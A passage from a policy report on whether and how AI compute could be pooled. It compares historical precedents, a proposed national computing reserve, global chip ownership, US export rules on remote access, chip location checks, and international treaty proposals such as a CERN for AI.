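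The consortium is good evidence that competing cloud companies can quickly pool small amounts of compute for a shared cause, but poor evidence that labs would pool compute for frontier AI. Without formal agreements, the consortium could support only open, publishable work, while a lab's model weights and training methods are secrets worth billions of dollars. The cloud companies also gave up little that competitors could exploit, whereas a frontier lab that donated much of its research compute would fall behind any lab that didn't.

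Debt mattered little for the same reason. A company can donate spare machine time and still pay its lenders, but a project that used most of a supplier's capacity would have to replace the rent the supplier lost.

### Proposals for a standing reserve

The consortium's organizers wanted a permanent version. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) set out a federal plan for one, modeled partly on CRAF. Government, universities and companies would agree in advance to provide computing, data and experts in an emergency, and would practice at least once a year.

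The plan's main incentive was extra hardware. The government could pay for additional capacity when a federally funded computing center bought a new system. The center would use the extra capacity for its own work in normal times and, in return, release a much larger share of the system in a crisis. Experience at federal agencies suggested that about 20% extra would be enough. A program office and the software to link the machines would cost only about $4 million a year.

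The council also reported that moving computers to pandemic research had delayed other science, and that setting up the consortium in a hurry had overloaded its staff. The computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of seven respondents to a request for comments, warned that an emergency could disable the reserve's own machines. It also thought members should not be able to refuse a request that matched their resources, a stricter rule than the volunteers of 2020 had accepted.

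Brase and colleagues endorsed the reserve, but two of them, Helland and Parashar, had also helped write the government's plan. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) gives a more cautious picture. It describes a 2024 exercise in which 20 experts, mostly from government, worked through a hypothetical gas leak and volcanic eruption. The participants thought agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but getting legal authority to share their computers could take months, even during a crisis. They had not settled which emergencies the reserve was for, and the organizers had left private industry's involvement for a later exercise.

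The reserve has not advanced much since. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists several agencies but no companies as members of the reserve's pilot office. The latest activity NITRD lists is a workshop in March 2025.

This reserve was meant for disaster research, so an AI version would need to be far larger. A reserve equal to 20% of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025 would be about 1.2 million H100e, which would cost around $14 billion a year to rent. Its chips would also need constant replacement to keep up with the labs, so storing them the way the government stores medical supplies would waste most of their value. Standby rights over whatever machines the labs are currently using would keep their value much better.

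A large call-up could also do harm. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that AI agents increasingly manage important work in government, banking and health care, so disruptions to the data centers they run on could endanger vital services. A reserve would need rules about which customers' service it could interrupt.

### Which degree of pooling does each case support?

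The consortium is a precedent for voluntary priority access for small, open projects, such as safety experiments on public models. CRAF is a precedent for priority access on a larger scale, agreed and paid for in advance, in a short emergency. Either arrangement could start with the labs' consent, though rivals that coordinated closely might still want the antitrust protection of an approved voluntary agreement.

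The Controlled Materials Plan is a precedent for compulsory priority. It is a better model for directing new chips to a project than for moving clusters that a lab already uses.

The railroads are the only precedent for taking over nearly all of an industry's capacity for years. The government took over the use of the lines but left the owners with their property and debts, so the arrangement most resembles a transfer of contracts. A wartime law explicitly allowed the takeover, and doing the same with data centers would probably need a new act of Congress.

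None of the four is a precedent for transferring ownership. The government came to own many factories during the Second World War, but mainly by paying for new ones, which it often leased to private companies to run. The AI equivalent would be a government building its own data centers and hiring a lab or cloud company to operate them.

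## What would an international pool need from other countries?

An international pool would need other countries' permission more than their chips, because most AI chips are already in the United States. What each government could offer or block depends on where the chips are, who owns them, and which country's laws bind the owner.

The same chips can be owned by a company in one country, used by a company from another and subject to the export rules of a third. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Ownership figures would count those chips as the Japanese company's, although Tencent uses them, and US export rules apply to them because an American company designed them.

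### Where the chips are and who owns them

Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records, along with data on China's own production, to estimate each country's share of the computing power added since 2022. The US share is growing, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何映辰, 2026) reports that it reached 78% for the first half of 2026.

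| | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, chips acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | At least 74% | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | At most 21% |

The American ownership figure combines the five hyperscalers' 71% of the world total with the nearly 3% at SpaceX's two Colossus campuses. It leaves out CoreWeave and other American neoclouds, which are counted in the last column. American companies also own some of the chips in "everywhere else", so other governments have less compute of their own to contribute than the map suggests.

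Ownership of global compute may not change much by 2031. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will own about 5%, China 15% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, which would leave 69% for American owners.

### China's chips and the ones it rents

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is about 2 million. Legal purchases and domestic chips account for roughly half of that. Smuggling probably accounts for much of the rest, since Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e (median; range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025.

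The true figure could be higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If that figure is IT power, it equals between 1.0 million H100e (if all the chips were H100s) and 1.8 million (if all were GB200s).

Huawei has become China's largest source of AI compute by rated speed, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A pool that included China would also gain chips that few labs outside China have written software for.

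Chinese labs rent more compute abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure is based on reported deals, and the upper one is an estimate of everything available to rent. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure.

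ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total compute. One analyst counted chips, including estimated access to Western clouds, and reached 2.7 million H100e. Another estimated how many chips it would take to do the work that Chinese AI systems do, and reached 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate depends on the assumption that only 20% of China's fleet is working at any moment. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million.

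Beijing could not simply commit the rented compute to a joint project. Like OpenAI at Abilene, the Chinese labs have only contract rights, and the machines are in countries that Beijing does not govern.

### Who could give orders at a site abroad?

American labs have planned large sites in the Gulf and Europe. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. That July, OpenAI said it planned to be the first customer at a 230 MW site near Narvik, Norway, which the British neocloud Nscale would develop with the Norwegian company Aker. Plans like these often change, but the two sites illustrate different legal positions.

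| Action | Host government | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off electricity or close the building | Yes | No |
| Take possession of the chips | Yes, if its own law allows | Only with the host's help |
| Tell an American operator whom to serve | Yes, at that site | Probably, through the parent company |
| Tell a foreign operator whom to serve | Yes | Indirectly, through export rules |
| Stop new chips from arriving | Yes, through import controls | Yes, through export licenses |

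The US government could pressure Oracle over the machines in Abu Dhabi because Oracle is an American company. Neither developer at Narvik is American, so US officials would have to work through the customer or the export rules. The DPA probably would not let them give orders to a Norwegian landlord.

Neither the Emirates nor the United States could easily produce a working cluster alone. The Emirates could seize the chips, but would then lose Oracle's staff and software, and probably any further shipments from Nvidia. If the United States ordered Oracle to serve a project that the Emirates opposed, the Emirates could turn off the power. A pool that used such a site would therefore need a treaty or contract in which the host promised to supply electricity, admit staff and not seize the equipment.

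War could disrupt these sites regardless of what the host country had promised. An April 2026 Epoch AI newsletter on the war in Iran concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not derail the wider buildout.

### How export licenses control the use of chips

The United States can attach conditions to chip exports. In November 2025 it authorized G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those chips would need roughly a tenth of the power planned for Stargate UAE, so filling the site depends on further licenses for G42 or its American partners.

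License conditions can also cover who uses the chips after they are sold. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which covered sales of certain chips to China, required buyers to screen remote users. It also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the maker shipped to American customers. In principle, a license could require a foreign data center to reserve part of its capacity for an international project.

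The rules became much stricter on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency (BIS), requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

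Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 counts for 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the threshold. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among linked data centers. A data center that takes on Chinese customers after it receives its chips also needs a license.

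Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot remotely repossess chips in Japan or Malaysia, but it can stop the owner from getting new ones, which is a serious threat to a cloud company.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted to China. American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. An American cloud company could therefore supply a pool from Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could.

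These rules would be a manageable nuisance for a project limited to the United States and its close allies, but a project with China would need American approval almost immediately. Even a modest safety experiment that gave a Chinese lab 1,000 H100s in Singapore would exceed the threshold. Moving the lab's subsidiary out of China would not help, because the existing license requirement for chip purchases also depends on where the parent company is headquartered (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

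Inside the United States, by contrast, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in data centers, Tan wrote in May, because a sale to a data center operator there is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let BIS treat remote access itself as an export. Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as pending in December.

### Location checks

Governments could use location checks to learn whether chips have stayed where their licenses allow. In one method, the chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further.

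A location check could reveal that a chip licensed for Malaysia was in Beijing, but it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which is across a narrow strait. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest among US policymakers in using such checks to detect smuggling. In an international pool, the checks could help confirm that members had declared their chips, but they would not show who was using a chip or what it was computing.

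### What treaty proposals would do with the chips

Some proposals would pool compute, while others would only watch it. The most detailed of the second kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out how it would work:

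1. The United States and China lead a coalition and form its first executive council.

2. Members find existing chips through company reports, supply records, power use, inspections and intelligence, and track new ones from the factory.

3. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. Inspectors have continuing physical access to the sites until chips can reliably report their own use.

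4. The coalition bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need its approval, and smaller ones do not.

An unmonitored group of sixteen H100s could cross the lower threshold of 10²² operations but would struggle to cross the higher one of 10²⁴. At half their rated 8-bit speed, the chips would take about a week to reach the first and two years to reach the second. At the same half speed, the five frontier labs' combined compute at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three minutes. Under these thresholds, nearly all of that compute would have to run existing models or stand idle.

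Owners would keep their chips under this plan. A large data center could presumably become a monitored site without moving its chips, but smaller owners would have to move theirs to such a site. Moving them could breach the owners' leases and loan agreements, so governments would probably need to pass laws overriding those terms.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also relies on inspection, but more of it is automatic. Chips would report how much they had computed both to their custodian and to an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Signatories would write limits agreed through the agency into national law.

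Proposals for a joint laboratory would require more. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the world's only AGI project, with a global cap on everyone else's compute. Its staff would hold security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. MAGIC would therefore need to own its machines or have exclusive use of whole sites, rather than priority access to an ordinary commercial cloud, and a host government would have to guarantee its access.

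In a milder version, called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, members could buy new chips, so no lab would have to surrender its own. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that members could share the cost of building and running a large cluster that any big research project could use. At the $35 billion per gigawatt used earlier for OpenAI's deals, a 1 GW cluster would cost more than 20 times CERN's annual budget.

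| Proposal | Effect on existing chips | What members would share |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Owners keep them in monitored sites | Inspection |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Owners keep them and report their use | Inspection |
| MAGIC | A cap limits their use elsewhere | Control of one laboratory, with its own or exclusively leased machines |
| CERN for AI | Little or none | The cost of a new cluster and access to it |

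### Objections from states that would lose capacity

Tan expects countries that host data centers to object that controls on remote users would make them lose revenue and business relationships and would extend American authority over buildings in their territory. Singapore was already reviewing the November rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

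Such objections have worked before. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes how the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip imports for countries including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. American partners and industry protested, and the Trump administration never enforced the rule. The November rule formally rescinded it.

Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would use sanctions if incentives failed. Their limits would also bind the United States and China, so they are easier to defend as fair than the Diffusion Rule's caps on other countries. But a country that gave up its clusters would rely on machines it did not control, so it would want a guarantee that the council could not cut it off in an unrelated dispute.

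Smaller states could also object that Washington and Beijing would run the council. Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt faster, and that other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join later. This would reassure the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines, more than it would reassure Malaysia. *Computing Power* instead proposes that a CERN for AI have members representing every region, which would probably be fairer but slower.

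The United States would lose the most capacity for frontier training, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the country's technological lead. They argue that racing is more dangerous, and that if the United States halted alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. China might welcome an end to the American lead but would have to let inspectors examine its smuggled chips and Huawei clusters.

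States that refused to cooperate could turn to Chinese chips, a risk Tan raises about cloud controls. This threat is weak for now because China has few chips to export. It also depends on China staying outside the agreement, and Scher and colleagues' plan includes China from the start.

### What governments did about compute in 2026

The main official measures of 2026 restricted access to compute and did not provide for sharing it. The January rule allowed limited chip sales to China, but the Chinese government has its own controls. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to go to the mainland, where Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated 8-bit speed as an H100, so those idle chips were equivalent to almost all the compute SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

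The November rule could provoke retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two countries then suspended both measures for a year. BIS (2026) credited the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual and suggests the rule was part of wider policy toward China. If so, the United States could trade the rule away in a later deal, and licenses for a joint safety cluster would be a fairly small first concession.
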